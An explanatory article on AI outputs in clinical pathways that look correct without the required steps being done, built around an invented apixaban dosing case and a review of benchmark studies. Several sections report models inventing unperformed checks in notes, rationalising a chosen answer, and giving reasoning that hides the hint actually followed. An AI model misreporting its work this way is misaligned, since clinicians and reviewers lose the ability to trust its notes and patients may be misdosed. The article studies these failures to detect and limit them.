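# Process-output mismatch in AI-assisted clinical pathways, and how far structured templates limit it

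## Clinical pathways and what it means for an AI output not to follow one

A clinical pathway is a written plan of the steps, decisions and checks that care for a given condition should follow. Hospitals usually derive their pathways from guidelines, and pathways have been widespread since the 1980s for strokes, hip replacements, sepsis and many other conditions. AI systems now draft notes, propose treatments and sometimes place orders within these pathways. "Process-output mismatch" is a descriptive label for an output that looks acceptable, and can even be correct, although nobody followed the process required to produce it.

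### Guidelines, protocols and pathways

The terminology is inconsistent. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Clinical pathways as a quality strategy* (2019) cites a study that found 84 different terms for roughly this kind of document, including "care map" and "critical pathway". In Bulgaria, a "clinical pathway" is a billing category, and hospitals receive one flat rate for each.

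A guideline is the most general of the documents that people confuse with a clinical pathway. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as statements with recommendations based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. They help clinicians and patients make decisions, and they are not mandatory. A protocol is much narrower and stricter, and lists the prescribed steps for one task, such as a blood transfusion. A clinical pathway covers a longer period of care and several professions. *Definition of Healthcare Decision-Making Support Tools* (2026), a reference sheet from the Scottish health board NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, includes in its definition of a pathway the sequence of interventions, who is responsible for them, the timelines and the decision points.

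A guideline may recommend outpatient rehabilitation. The local pathway, in an example from the European Observatory, adds when to submit the referral and to whom. An AI output that says "refer for outpatient rehabilitation" can therefore agree with the guideline but not follow the pathway, if no referral is made.

### Why a pathway prescribes steps as well as results

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005, a reprint of a 1966 paper) gives the classic account of why results alone are not enough to judge care. Many things besides care affect how a patient fares, some results take decades to appear, and a bad result does not by itself show where the care went wrong. Examining the process instead shows whether clinicians applied what is already known to be good care. Donabedian still called results the ultimate validators of quality, and he thought judgements of process less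 stable than judgements of results.

The evidence that pathways help patients is decent but patchy. Cochrane's *Effects of clinical pathways in hospitals on patient outcomes*, a 2025 review of 58 studies, compared pathways with usual care. Where hospitals introduced a pathway on its own, 10% of patients had complications, compared with 17% under usual care, and stays were about 1.1 days shorter. The reviewers could not tell whether pathways reduce deaths in hospital, and they found at most a slight rise in adherence to recommended practice. Because these results are for whole pathways, they do not show that every step is useful, so a skipped step is not by itself proof of harm.

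The steps do different jobs, and the official US label for apixaban (brand name Eliquis), a drug that lowers the risk of blood clots, has examples of several. According to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, nobody with active pathological bleeding should take the drug, so someone has to do a safety check for bleeding before the first tablet. Other steps have to happen in a set order. When a patient switches from warfarin, an older anticoagulant, the clinician stops warfarin and starts apixaban once a clotting measure called the INR is below 2.0. Taking the same two actions in the reverse order leaves the patient on both anticoagulants for some days, which raises the risk of bleeding. Other steps gather evidence, such as the patient's age, weight and kidney function, which the clinician needs to choose the dose.

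Evidence can also be out of date. *Process & Planning Overview* (Beale, 2020), a design document for the open health-record standard openEHR, distinguishes the patient's true state from the value stored in a database. A rule about heart rate or weight refers to the patient's current value, so a measurement from three years ago is not adequate.

Consent and later review depend more on how a hospital organises its work. *Multi-center disease-specific management system* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes pathway software for cancer care at West China Hospital and its partner hospitals. Staff upload a photo of the informed consent when they enrol a patient. If the record lacks TNM staging, the standard description of a tumour's size and spread, the software issues a mandatory reminder, moves the patient up the list and notifies quality-control staff. It also compares the actual care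 with the standard pathway, so a reviewer can see whether anyone ordered the drugs and procedures in the plan.

### Where AI enters

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) lists diagnosis, screening, treatment planning, documentation and triage among the areas of care that now use AI. In several of these, the AI is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text before it. After developers train it on a very large body of writing, it can turn the transcript of a consultation into a clinic note, summarise a long record or answer a question about treatment. Generating text does not carry out clinical steps such as weighing a patient or telephoning a pharmacist, and because of how the models learn, the text can mention a step whether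 or not anyone took it.

What it means to follow the pathway depends on the LLM's task. When an LLM drafts a consultation note, the clinician performs most of the required steps, and the draft may misreport them. When it recommends a treatment, the required steps include collecting the facts the recommendation is based on. An agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a record search or an ordering screen, over several steps. It carries out part of the pathway itself, so a log of its actions is evidence of what took place. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on audits of patient records, uses "agent" only for whatever performs the task and "system" for the complete set-up of model, surrounding software, instructions and tools. Hospitals buy systems, and the same model may be able to look up a patient's weight in one hospital but lack the tool to do so in another.

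Designers often have the LLM complete a structured template, a fixed set of headings or fields that an input or output must fill. A familiar example is a discharge summary with fields for diagnosis, drugs and follow-up. Designers hope that readers will notice an empty "weight" field more easily than a missing sentence in free text.

AI text, including its errors, gets into the medical record. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Harmful text in a record is therefore a hazard, but how often it injures someone is a separate question that is harder to answer.

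### An illustrative case: starting apixaban

Consider an invented patient. She is 82 and has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can let clots form and cause a stroke. She is about to start apixaban. The recommended dose for most patients is 5 mg twice daily. Under the US label it falls to 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two of these hold:

- age 80 or over
- body weight 60 kg or less
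- serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, of 1.5 mg/dL or more

Her creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL. Her record contains no weight. The AI system's note recommends apixaban 5 mg twice daily.

She meets the age criterion for the lower dose but not the creatinine criterion, so the right dose depends on her weight. If she weighs 70 kg, 5 mg is correct, and the note is right by chance. If she weighs 58 kg, the right dose is 2.5 mg, and the note would give her twice the recommended amount of a drug that can cause serious and sometimes fatal bleeding. The note is identical in both cases, so a clinician could not tell from reading it whether the dose is right.

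Weight decides the dose only when a patient meets exactly one of the other two criteria. With a creatinine of 1.6, she would meet both and would get 2.5 mg whatever she weighed. A 70-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 meets neither, so the dose stays at 5 mg at any weight. A pathway might still have staff weigh every patient, since that is simpler than working out who can skip it, and who can skip it may change. If she weighs 70 kg and her creatinine later rises to 1.5, she meets two criteria and the recommended dose drops, which is a good reason for the pathway to include a review after the prescription.

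The right dose of apixaban also depends on what other drugs the patient takes. Some drugs, including ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir, raise the level of apixaban in the blood. A patient on 5 mg who takes one of them needs half the dose, and a patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. We assume the woman in the example takes none of these drugs, so only her weight is in doubt.

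Suppose a system wrote 5 mg for every patient like her without checking their weight. If eight in ten of them weighed more than 60 kg, the system would get the dose right 80% of the time. All of its errors would affect the lightest patients, whom the weight criterion is meant to protect.

### Five forms of mismatch

Researchers describe this problem in several ways. Chatrath and colleagues write of an "outcome–process gap" and aim to distinguish a defensible conclusion from a lucky guess. The term "pathway adherence" appears in the title of *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026). "Unsafe route" comes from *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), in which Chen, Jiang and colleagues examined correct diagnoses that AI systems reached through potentially harmful decisions. The failures behind these terms take at least five forms, which are worth distinguishing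 because they leave different traces.

| Form | What happened | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|---|
| Step omitted | Nobody carried out a required step | Nobody weighs the patient |
| Step out of order | Every step took place, but in the wrong sequence | The pharmacist checks her drug list for interactions after she has taken the first tablets |
| Decision made before its evidence | The system settled on an answer while a fact it depends on was still unknown | The note fixes the dose at 5 mg, and the weight arrives the next day |
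| Step reported but not done | The output contains a claim that a step took place, and it did not | The note reads "weight 68 kg, dose criteria reviewed", and nobody has weighed her |
| Action without permission | Someone or something acted without the approval or consent that the pathway requires | An agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy before a prescriber has signed it |

The two forms can occur together, as in the example, where nobody obtained the weight and the system chose a dose without it. If a nurse weighs the patient the next morning, finds 58 kg, and nobody reopens the prescription, the omission is corrected, but the dose, chosen before the weight was known, is still wrong. Both forms are common in practice. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the leading failures that physicians identified were omitted time-critical actions and premature closure, which means settling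 on an answer too early.

Some answers to a clinical question can need more evidence than others. CliniCARE-Bench includes an audit question on whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A single creatinine value in that window justifies a "yes" if it is high enough. A "no" requires at least two values, because one normal result could miss the peak. With no values, the correct verdict is "Indeterminate: Lack of Data". The equivalent for the 82-year-old would be a note containing a request to weigh her but no dose.

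A false report of a step is arguably worse than a gap, since a reader who sees "weight 68 kg" has no reason to check whether the patient was weighed. A false report can also arise when an order is mistaken for a completed step, which is why the same CT question requires the time of the scan rather than the time it was ordered. The problem predates AI. Donabedian describes an investigation by Lembcke, who doubted that key statements in medical records could be taken at face value. At one hospital, the pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining, in 60 to 65% of curettage samples, when the true figure was between 5 and 8%.

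Records can also mislead by omitting steps that were done. Donabedian discusses whether someone who grades care from the record is grading the care or the record-keeping. A missing weight might only mean that a nurse weighed the patient and did not write it down. This makes little difference for an AI system that works from the record alone, because it could not have used an unrecorded weight to work out the dose.

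### Factual errors and justified departures

A factual error is a false statement about the patient or about medicine, and it can occur with or without a mismatch. Suppose the clinic's scales read 4 kg too high, so a patient who weighs 58 kg is recorded as 62 kg. Her 5 mg prescription is wrong even though the staff followed every step, so there is an error but no mismatch. For the 70 kg patient whom nobody weighed, there is a mismatch but the dose is correct. Reporting a step that was not done is always both a mismatch and a factual error, because the false statement is about the process.

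Clinicians also depart from pathways on purpose, and often they should. The Institute of Medicine's committee said explicitly that guidelines should not dictate one-size-fits-all care, and the same applies to pathways based on them. The usual response is to record the departure. The European Pathway Association's definition in *About care pathways* includes documenting, monitoring and evaluating "variances", which are differences between planned and actual care.

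Suppose the 82-year-old has a broken hip and cannot stand, and the ward has no bed scales. A doctor judges that she is well over 60 kg, writes down the estimate and the reason for it, prescribes 5 mg and arranges for staff to weigh her as soon as they can. This departs from the pathway, which requires a measured weight, but the doctor knew about the step, had the authority to decide, had a reason specific to this patient, and left a record that a colleague can question. A reviewer may still think the estimate was poor, but that is a dispute about clinical judgement. The AI note gives the same dose without recording a weight, an estimate or a reason.

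## Why a fluent output can omit or invent a required step

An LLM that writes such a note may still be able to state the dosing rule for apixaban correctly. The error often comes from the texts the model learned to imitate and from the way it gets from a case to an answer.

### Learning from finished notes

An LLM is trained to predict the next token in existing texts, nearly all of which are finished documents. A discharge summary gives the patient's weight but does not show whether somebody measured it or copied it from an old letter. The model therefore learns much more about what a complete note looks like than about the work that has to come first.

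Suppose a number follows the word "Weight" in 95 of every 100 notes, and "not recorded" follows it in the other five. A model that had learned only this pattern would usually write a believable number, drawn from the range of weights common in such notes. Imitating patterns in notes also leads to omissions. If doctors rarely record asking about bleeding before prescribing an anticoagulant, a plan that leaves the question out looks normal. Whether the model invents a step or omits it depends a good deal on whether notes usually mention that step.

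Real systems do better than this, because developers also train them to follow instructions and flag missing information. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent systems real laboratory reports to interpret and deducted points for serious errors, including treating a test that nobody had done as a valid result. On average, the systems incurred only 4.5% of the possible penalty points. Interpreting a report may be easier than completing a note, though, because in a note something normally follows every heading.

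Clinicians' own notes also describe work that nobody did, so a model that imitated those notes perfectly would reproduce the fault. The best direct evidence comes from *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019). Trained observers followed emergency medicine residents in two teaching hospitals, recorded the conversations and ticked off each part of the physical examination. The residents believed the study was about how they used their time. Three of the twelve withdrew when they learned its real purpose, leaving nine physicians and 180 patient visits.

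The residents' notes listed symptoms from a median of 14 body systems, but the recordings supported a median of five. Observation confirmed 38.5% of the body systems that the notes gave as discussed. Much of the excess came from a stock sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that sentence, the confirmed share was 54.2%. Observation also confirmed 53.2% of the documented physical examinations that an observer could have seen. Some of the gap may reflect work by supervising physicians, who also signed the notes but whom the observers did not follow. The study covered only nine trainees from one programme, so its results may not apply to other physicians.

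Unsupported entries were more common for examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm a documented abdominal or genitourinary examination in only 3 of 55 cases, but failed to confirm a documented ear, nose and throat examination in 27 of 33. Physicians mostly did the relevant examination and let the note include others they had not done. Berdahl and colleagues point to auto-filled text as a likely reason, and to US rules that have tied payment to documentation since 1995. Neither reason applies to an LLM, but a model trained on such notes would learn to associate stomach pain with documenting a normal ear examination.

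### Five failure modes

In *Answer Engineering*, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) list five ways in which an LLM's output departs from a protocol. They drew the list from earlier research before testing their own remedy on cases of sudden hearing loss. The examples below are invented and involve the apixaban patient.

- Unfaithful visible reasoning: the explanation does not reflect what produced the answer. The note justifies 5 mg by her kidney function, but the model would have written 5 mg at any creatinine level because that is the usual dose.
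- Prompt and stem drift: the reasoning gradually loses touch with the case description (the "stem"). The case says that she stopped warfarin yesterday and has an INR of 2.6. Four paragraphs later, the plan treats her as new to anticoagulants and starts apixaban today.
- Rationalisation of a chosen answer: the model settles on 5 mg and then writes a tidy review of the criteria, including "weight: no concern", to support it.
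- Local protocol inconsistency: the reasoning is sound except at one critical point. The model has her weight, 58 kg, but states that the dose falls only when all three criteria hold, and so arrives at 5 mg.
- Omission of a mandatory step: the plan covers dose, interactions and follow-up, and nobody is told to check for active bleeding.

The list does not show how common each mode is, and the first and third overlap heavily. It also has no separate entry for fabrication, which means stating that something was found or done when the evidence does not support it. Rationalisation is the closest entry, because an explanation written to support a dose can easily include a check that never took place.

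### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Many systems write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, along with the answer. These steps can influence the answer only if the model writes them first, and even then they may not.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. This is strong evidence that the visible reasoning was unfaithful, since a clinician would have read medical arguments for an option that the model picked because of a suggestion. On a ward,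 the hint might be a doctor's message saying "starting her on 5 mg, please write it up". By contrast, putting the correct option in the same position in every worked example barely shifted the models' choices.

Another approach is to delete something the model cited and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 exam questions. One question concerned a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited the facial features and the heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer. Across all the models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed, and the share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%).

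These figures probably overstate the problem. For example, an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL meets all three criteria for the lower dose of apixaban, and only two are required. Deleting any one of them leaves the right dose at 2.5 mg, so a flawless reasoner who used all three would score zero on this test. Easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, which may be why correct answers scored so badly. Consistent with this, Bolla and colleagues found that the score rose on harder questions.

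Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, partly avoid this difficulty by examining the reasoning text as well as the answer. They changed a clinical detail in each question and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the change. When the question was changed to ask about preventing *chronic* mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about *acute* mountain sickness and gave the same drug as before, a small case of drift. Across all the edits, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change 72.9% of the time. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two doctors who checked a sample found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of cases, but the reasoning should still have addressed the patient in the question.

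Xu and colleagues also deleted or altered steps in the reasoning itself, and accuracy hardly changed. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. Calling reasoning decorative is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning need not misdescribe anything and may still help a reader check the result. The models whose reasoning they could read were mostly small and old by late-2026 standards, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

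Good evidence suggests that some stated reasoning is real. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. On questions that mainly required recall, the classifiers could often identify the answer near the start, long before the text gave any sign of a decision. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and written reasoning moved towards the answer at nearly the same rate. A second model, GPT-OSS, showed the same contrast less sharply. The recall result is the most direct support for the idea that a model can settle on an answer first and explain it afterwards.

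The type of model and the subject also matter. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing a reasoning step changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical exam questions. Choosing a standard dose for a standard patient is more like recalling a fact than solving a hard science problem. Written explanations may therefore be the poorest guide to how a model reached its answer when the pathway work is routine.

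### Anchoring on an early answer

The text a model has already written also affects what it writes next. If "likely panic attack" appears in the first line of an assessment, the model becomes more likely to give advice about anxiety further down and less likely to include a test for a clot in the lung. Doctors have a similar weakness, and AI researchers have borrowed the term "anchoring" from psychology, where it means giving too much weight to one early or striking piece of information.

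Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues documented this in GPT-4, now an older model, in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (2025). They built a classification of errors from 600 answers about breast and pancreatic cancer notes, then applied it to 822 answers about prostate cancer. GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its interpretations, and 85.4% of the errors were failures of reasoning, not comprehension. The most common were anchoring and confirmation bias, which here meant failing to check whether information supported the answer. Reasoning errors were associated with recommendations that departed from US cancer guidelines. Anchoring, confirmation bias and omission were also over-represented among recommendations that clinicians rated as potentially harmful. However, the annotators classified written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the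 answer.

Newer models still make this kind of error, though less often. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on management plans for invented patients. Even when given the relevant guidance, Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes followed a striking clinical clue instead of an explicit numerical cutoff. In the apixaban case, the clue might be the word "frail". Frailty is not one of the three criteria, but a model that relied on it could halve the dose of a frail 82-year-old who weighs 70 kg and should get 5 mg.

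### Recognising a recommendation without applying it

A model may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. The largest test of this is CPGBench (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*), which was built from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, an LLM wrote a conversation between a patient and a clinician in which the clinician applies it. In the recognition task, the tested model read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the model had to write the next reply. An LLM judge then decided whether the reply contained the recommendation.

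Among the eight models, the best adherence rate (63.18%, from GPT-5) was below the worst recognition rate (71.13%, from Baichuan-M2-32B). The gap widened for the 6,632 recommendations where an omission, delay or error could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model recognised a larger share of these than it did overall, but applied a smaller share. GPT-5 recognised 86.87% of them and applied 61.25%.

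The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Spotting a recommendation in a text is easier than producing it unprompted. The adherence score also covers only one reply, so a model that sensibly asked another question first would normally get no credit. Human raters gave half marks to about 44% of the replies they checked, but the judge could give only 0 or 1, and it gave 0 to more than half of those replies. The true size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although it appeared in all eight models and in every medical specialty.

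The models in CPGBench date from August 2025 or earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3 and Baichuan-M4, and found the same pattern. On multiple-choice questions about guidelines, every system got at least 311 of 319 right. On written cases that stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, the systems earned 29% to 66% of the available points. On real laboratory reports, where they had to work out the problem themselves, they earned 18% to 45%. They generally identified the relevant abnormalities in these reports (77% of the points on average) but rarely gave the next steps the physicians had specified (16%).

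Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because some points required the system to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt had not asked for one. The three sets of questions also differed in format, and no physicians took the test for comparison.

Bergamaschi and colleagues report much higher scores. On 3,200 cases drawn from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the recommendations 83.1% of the time unaided. Adding the exact relevant excerpt to its prompt raised this to 96.2%, removing about three-quarters of the shortfall. This suggests that the newest models fail more because the right rule is missing from the prompt than because they cannot apply it. However, the marking criteria came from the same excerpt, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded its own answers. Its ratings matched physicians' ratings exactly in 89% of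 a 200-case sample.

A model can also fail to find the right excerpt. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five guideline articles by title, it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of cases where the diagnosis was still open. A system that looks up the pathway only after settling on a diagnosis may retrieve the wrong pathway and follow it accurately.

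The steps missing in this study were condition-specific tests, safety checks before treatment and instructions for when to escalate. Nine primary care physicians who worked without AI on 200 of the cases omitted much the same steps and followed the recommendations 50.5% of the time. More than half of those cases were from hospital or specialist care, and doctors tend to write short plans, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would treat a patient. But it does show that experts can also write a sensible plan that omits a required step.

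### Why fluency misleads the reader

When a person writes a fluent, specific note, it is a fair sign that they did the work. A doctor who writes "58 kg, creatinine 1.2, dose reduced" has probably looked at the results, because inventing a consistent set of details takes effort and is risky. An LLM can produce consistent details as easily without the results as with them. Trusting a note because it is specific, which Berdahl and colleagues' findings suggest was already a little generous, therefore becomes much less reliable.

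An omitted step is even harder to notice than an invented one, because a well-written paragraph shows no gap where the step should be. The reader has to remember the required steps and check the text against them, which someone reading their fortieth note of the day may not do.

An explanation can add to the misplaced trust. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system that relies on a spurious correlation but gives a persuasive rationale that omits it. A careful reviewer with a checklist can be misled in the same way. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist verifies what an answer states, not why the model stated it, so an answer can be complete and correct even though the reasoning shown with it played no part in producing it.

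A doubtful reader might ask the model again or ask a second model. Bolla and colleagues found that models which repeated the same answer most consistently tended to have less influential stated reasons. Different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The 8.8% figure is less alarming given that a single model's cited concepts overlapped by only 3–14% between its own runs, and some of the difference may be wording. A more basic problem is that both models read the same record. If it omits the 82-year-old's weight, they can agree on 5 mg without that information.

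## Writing down the required process and scoring an output against it

A reviewer who wants to know whether anyone weighed the patient needs a list of required steps taken from the pathway rather than the model, and a way to score a note or a system against that list. Writing the list requires decisions that the guideline leaves open, and current scoring methods can produce quite different results for the same omission.

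### From a narrative guideline to checkable steps

Guidelines are prose written for clinicians. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, a review (Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues, February 2026), describes that prose as often ambiguous, conditional and dependent on unstated assumptions, so some meaning is lost when it is converted to a computable form. *CPGPrompt* (2026), which presents a method for turning guidelines into decision trees, names hedged wording as one of the difficulties. For example, "consider a lower dose in frail older patients" doesn't specify who counts as frail or whether "consider" obliges anyone to do anything. Somebody has to settle both points before a program or a second reader can check whether a clinician complied.

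A checkable version of a pathway needs at least the following kinds of entry, filled in here for the invented apixaban patient.

| Entry | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|
| Condition | The dose is 2.5 mg if at least two of the three criteria hold (age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more), and otherwise 5 mg |
| Order | Someone checks for active bleeding before the first tablet, and staff weigh the patient before the prescriber sets the dose |
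| Evidence needed | A measured weight with its date, a recent creatinine, the current drug list |
| Prohibited shortcut | Guessing the weight from a word such as "frail", or treating a request to weigh the patient as a weight |
| Allowed exception | If staff cannot weigh the patient, a doctor may record an estimate and the reason for it |

Even this table has gaps. It doesn't define "recent" in days, for example, and the hospital may have to choose the number. CliniCARE-Bench (Chatrath et al.) handles such choices by labelling the origin of every decision rule as a named guideline, established clinical knowledge, or an operational choice made for the benchmark. This practice is worth copying because ignoring a drug label is more serious than missing a local convention.

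The benchmark's question about kidney injury after a CT scan shows how much a short rule can leave out. The guideline's threshold is a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline, but the auditor has to know which value is the baseline. The benchmark uses the lowest result from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, it uses the admission result, and if that is missing too, an estimate for patients with known chronic kidney disease. A patient whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL nine months before admission, 1.3 on admission and 1.4 after the scan has a kidney injury by the first baseline but not by the second. For patients on long-term dialysis, the correct verdict is that the question has no clear answer, because their creatinine no longer reflects their own kidney function. The question does not cover whether the scan *caused* the injury.

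LLMs can now do much of the translation. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* used GPT-5.2 to convert each guideline in its benchmark, MEGA-CDP, into a tree of yes-or-no questions. Each question had to concern one observable fact, such as a symptom or a laboratory threshold. Conclusions could appear only at the ends of branches, since a question like "is the lower dose indicated?" would hide the steps needed to answer it. The model also had to quote the guideline sentences each question was based on and leave ambiguous passages ambiguous.

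The apixaban dosing rule can be written as a decision tree with six routes. If the 82-year-old weighs 70 kg, her route is: aged 80 or over, yes; 60 kg or less, no; creatinine 1.5 or more, no; give 5 mg. But her record doesn't include her weight, and the tree has no branch for "weight unknown", so she has no route through it. The tree also fixes the order of the three criteria, which the drug label does not require, and this causes trouble in scoring.

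*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) applied LLMs to guidelines from NICE, which issues them for England and Wales. Expert reviewers judged that the LLMs converted most recommendations correctly. A clinician still has to read the result, because a mistranslated rule would mark good care as wrong for every patient it covers.

### Older notations for pathways

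Researchers have written guidelines in computable form since at least the early 1990s. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) names Arden Syntax and PROforma as early frameworks that applied decision rules to structured patient data. Arden Syntax suits single rules, such as an alert for a high potassium result, while PROforma can express a plan with several tasks. For some of these formats, a rule executor can apply the rules using ordinary software without an LLM, but a reviewer who only wants to score care needs just the written rules.

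Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is a flowchart standard from outside medicine. Hoang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used it to chart a pathway for unstable angina. They picked out the key activities as milestones and fitted the rest between them. One kind of junction marked activities that could take place at the same time, and another marked alternatives, only one of which the patient should get. Unlike a single list of steps, a BPMN chart can therefore leave the order of two steps open where it makes no difference.

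Hoang and colleagues found 24 studies that wrote guidelines or pathways in computable form or measured adherence to them. Seven used ontologies (formal maps of concepts and their relations), six used BPMN and four used FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. Fourteen measured adherence, most often by turning each care step into a rule of the form "when this event happens and this condition holds, this action should follow" and comparing patients' records with the rules. Such rules can also cover timing, and one study encoded the 30-minute interval between intravenous antibiotics and a caesarean delivery.

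A few studies weighted the deviations. The Clinical Pathway Deviation Index combines added steps, omitted steps, changes in order, changes in duration and missing documentation. Missing documentation gets the lowest weight, and the other four count equally. An unnecessary blood test therefore counts as much as an omitted one, which is hard to defend clinically.

According to the review, the main problem with these methods is that they detect departures from a pathway but mostly cannot distinguish a justified departure from a mistake. The models rarely included the patient's other illnesses, the urgency of the case or the clinician's reasons. Few of the systems had reached real clinical settings, and clinicians often find the notations too technical to check.

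### Aligning an AI's steps with the reference steps

MEGA-CDP scores a model's whole sequence of steps at once against a reference pathway for each case. An LLM judge compares every reference step with every model step and rates each pair from 1 (unrelated or contradictory) to 5 (the same decision and the same logic). MEGA-CDP averages five ratings for each pair and rescales the average to a consistency score C between 0 and 1. The distance between the two steps is D = 1 − C.

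Dynamic time warping, a technique for comparing sequences of different lengths, then matches the two lists. The matching begins with the two first steps and ends with the two last ones. It never goes backwards or leaves a step out, although one step may belong to several pairs. Out of all the matchings that obey these rules, the program picks the one with the smallest total distance. If it contains K pairs, the pathway consistency cost is:

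cost = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K) / K

Zero is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result.

Suppose the 82-year-old's record does contain a weight, 70 kg, and the reference pathway has three steps: age, weight and creatinine. A model lists two steps. It notes her age, then her creatinine, and adds vaguely that nothing else calls for a lower dose. The judge's consistency scores might be:

| | Model's step 1: age | Model's step 2: creatinine |
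|---|---|---|
| Reference step 1: age | 1 | 0 |
| Reference step 2: weight | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reference step 3: creatinine | 0 | 1 |

The lowest-distance match pairs age with age, weight with the model's creatinine step, and creatinine with creatinine. The distances are 0, 0.8 and 0, so the average is 0.8 / 3 = 0.27.

The model skipped the fact that determines her dose, but this worsened its score by only about a quarter of the scale. Averaging across steps makes a missing decisive step look minor, especially in longer pathways. Reference pathways in the test set average about six steps. A model that omitted one of six steps and matched the rest perfectly would get a penalty of 1/6, or 0.17, which is lower than the average penalty of any model in the study.

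A harmless departure can have about the same cost as skipping the weight, or a higher one. If the model checks all three facts and adds one irrelevant question, the cost is 1/4 = 0.25. If it checks all three but checks creatinine before weight, the total distance is 2 and the cost is at least 0.5, although the order doesn't affect the dose. A reader who saw only the costs would rank the model that never checked the weight above the one that checked it last.

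The researchers also calculated a simpler score, the share of reference steps that the model matched in the right order, which would be two out of three in the first example. This score is easier to interpret, but it also counts every step equally.

The benchmark draws on 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines from 2020 to 2025. The trees contained 42,353 routes, and GPT-5.2 wrote an invented patient case for each one. The test ran 16 models on 7,458 of these cases. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the guideline and the complete case and writes out its steps and conclusion. In the multi-turn setting, it receives the guideline but must obtain the patient's details by asking one yes-or-no question at a time, and its questions count as its pathway. The table gives some of the results as percentages, where lower cost and higher accuracy are better.

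| Model | Single-turn cost | Single-turn accuracy | Multi-turn cost | Multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2 | 75.8 | 63.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 34.3 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 50.2 | 63.0 | 72.6 | 22.7 |

GPT-5.4 followed the reference steps most closely in the single-turn setting but reached correct conclusions less often than Qwen3-235B. The two Qwen3-30B models are a cleaner comparison because they were equally accurate but differed by 16 points in cost. The "thinking" version reasons at length before it answers, and it may have worked through steps that it then left out of its list. If so, the cost partly reflects how it reports its work.

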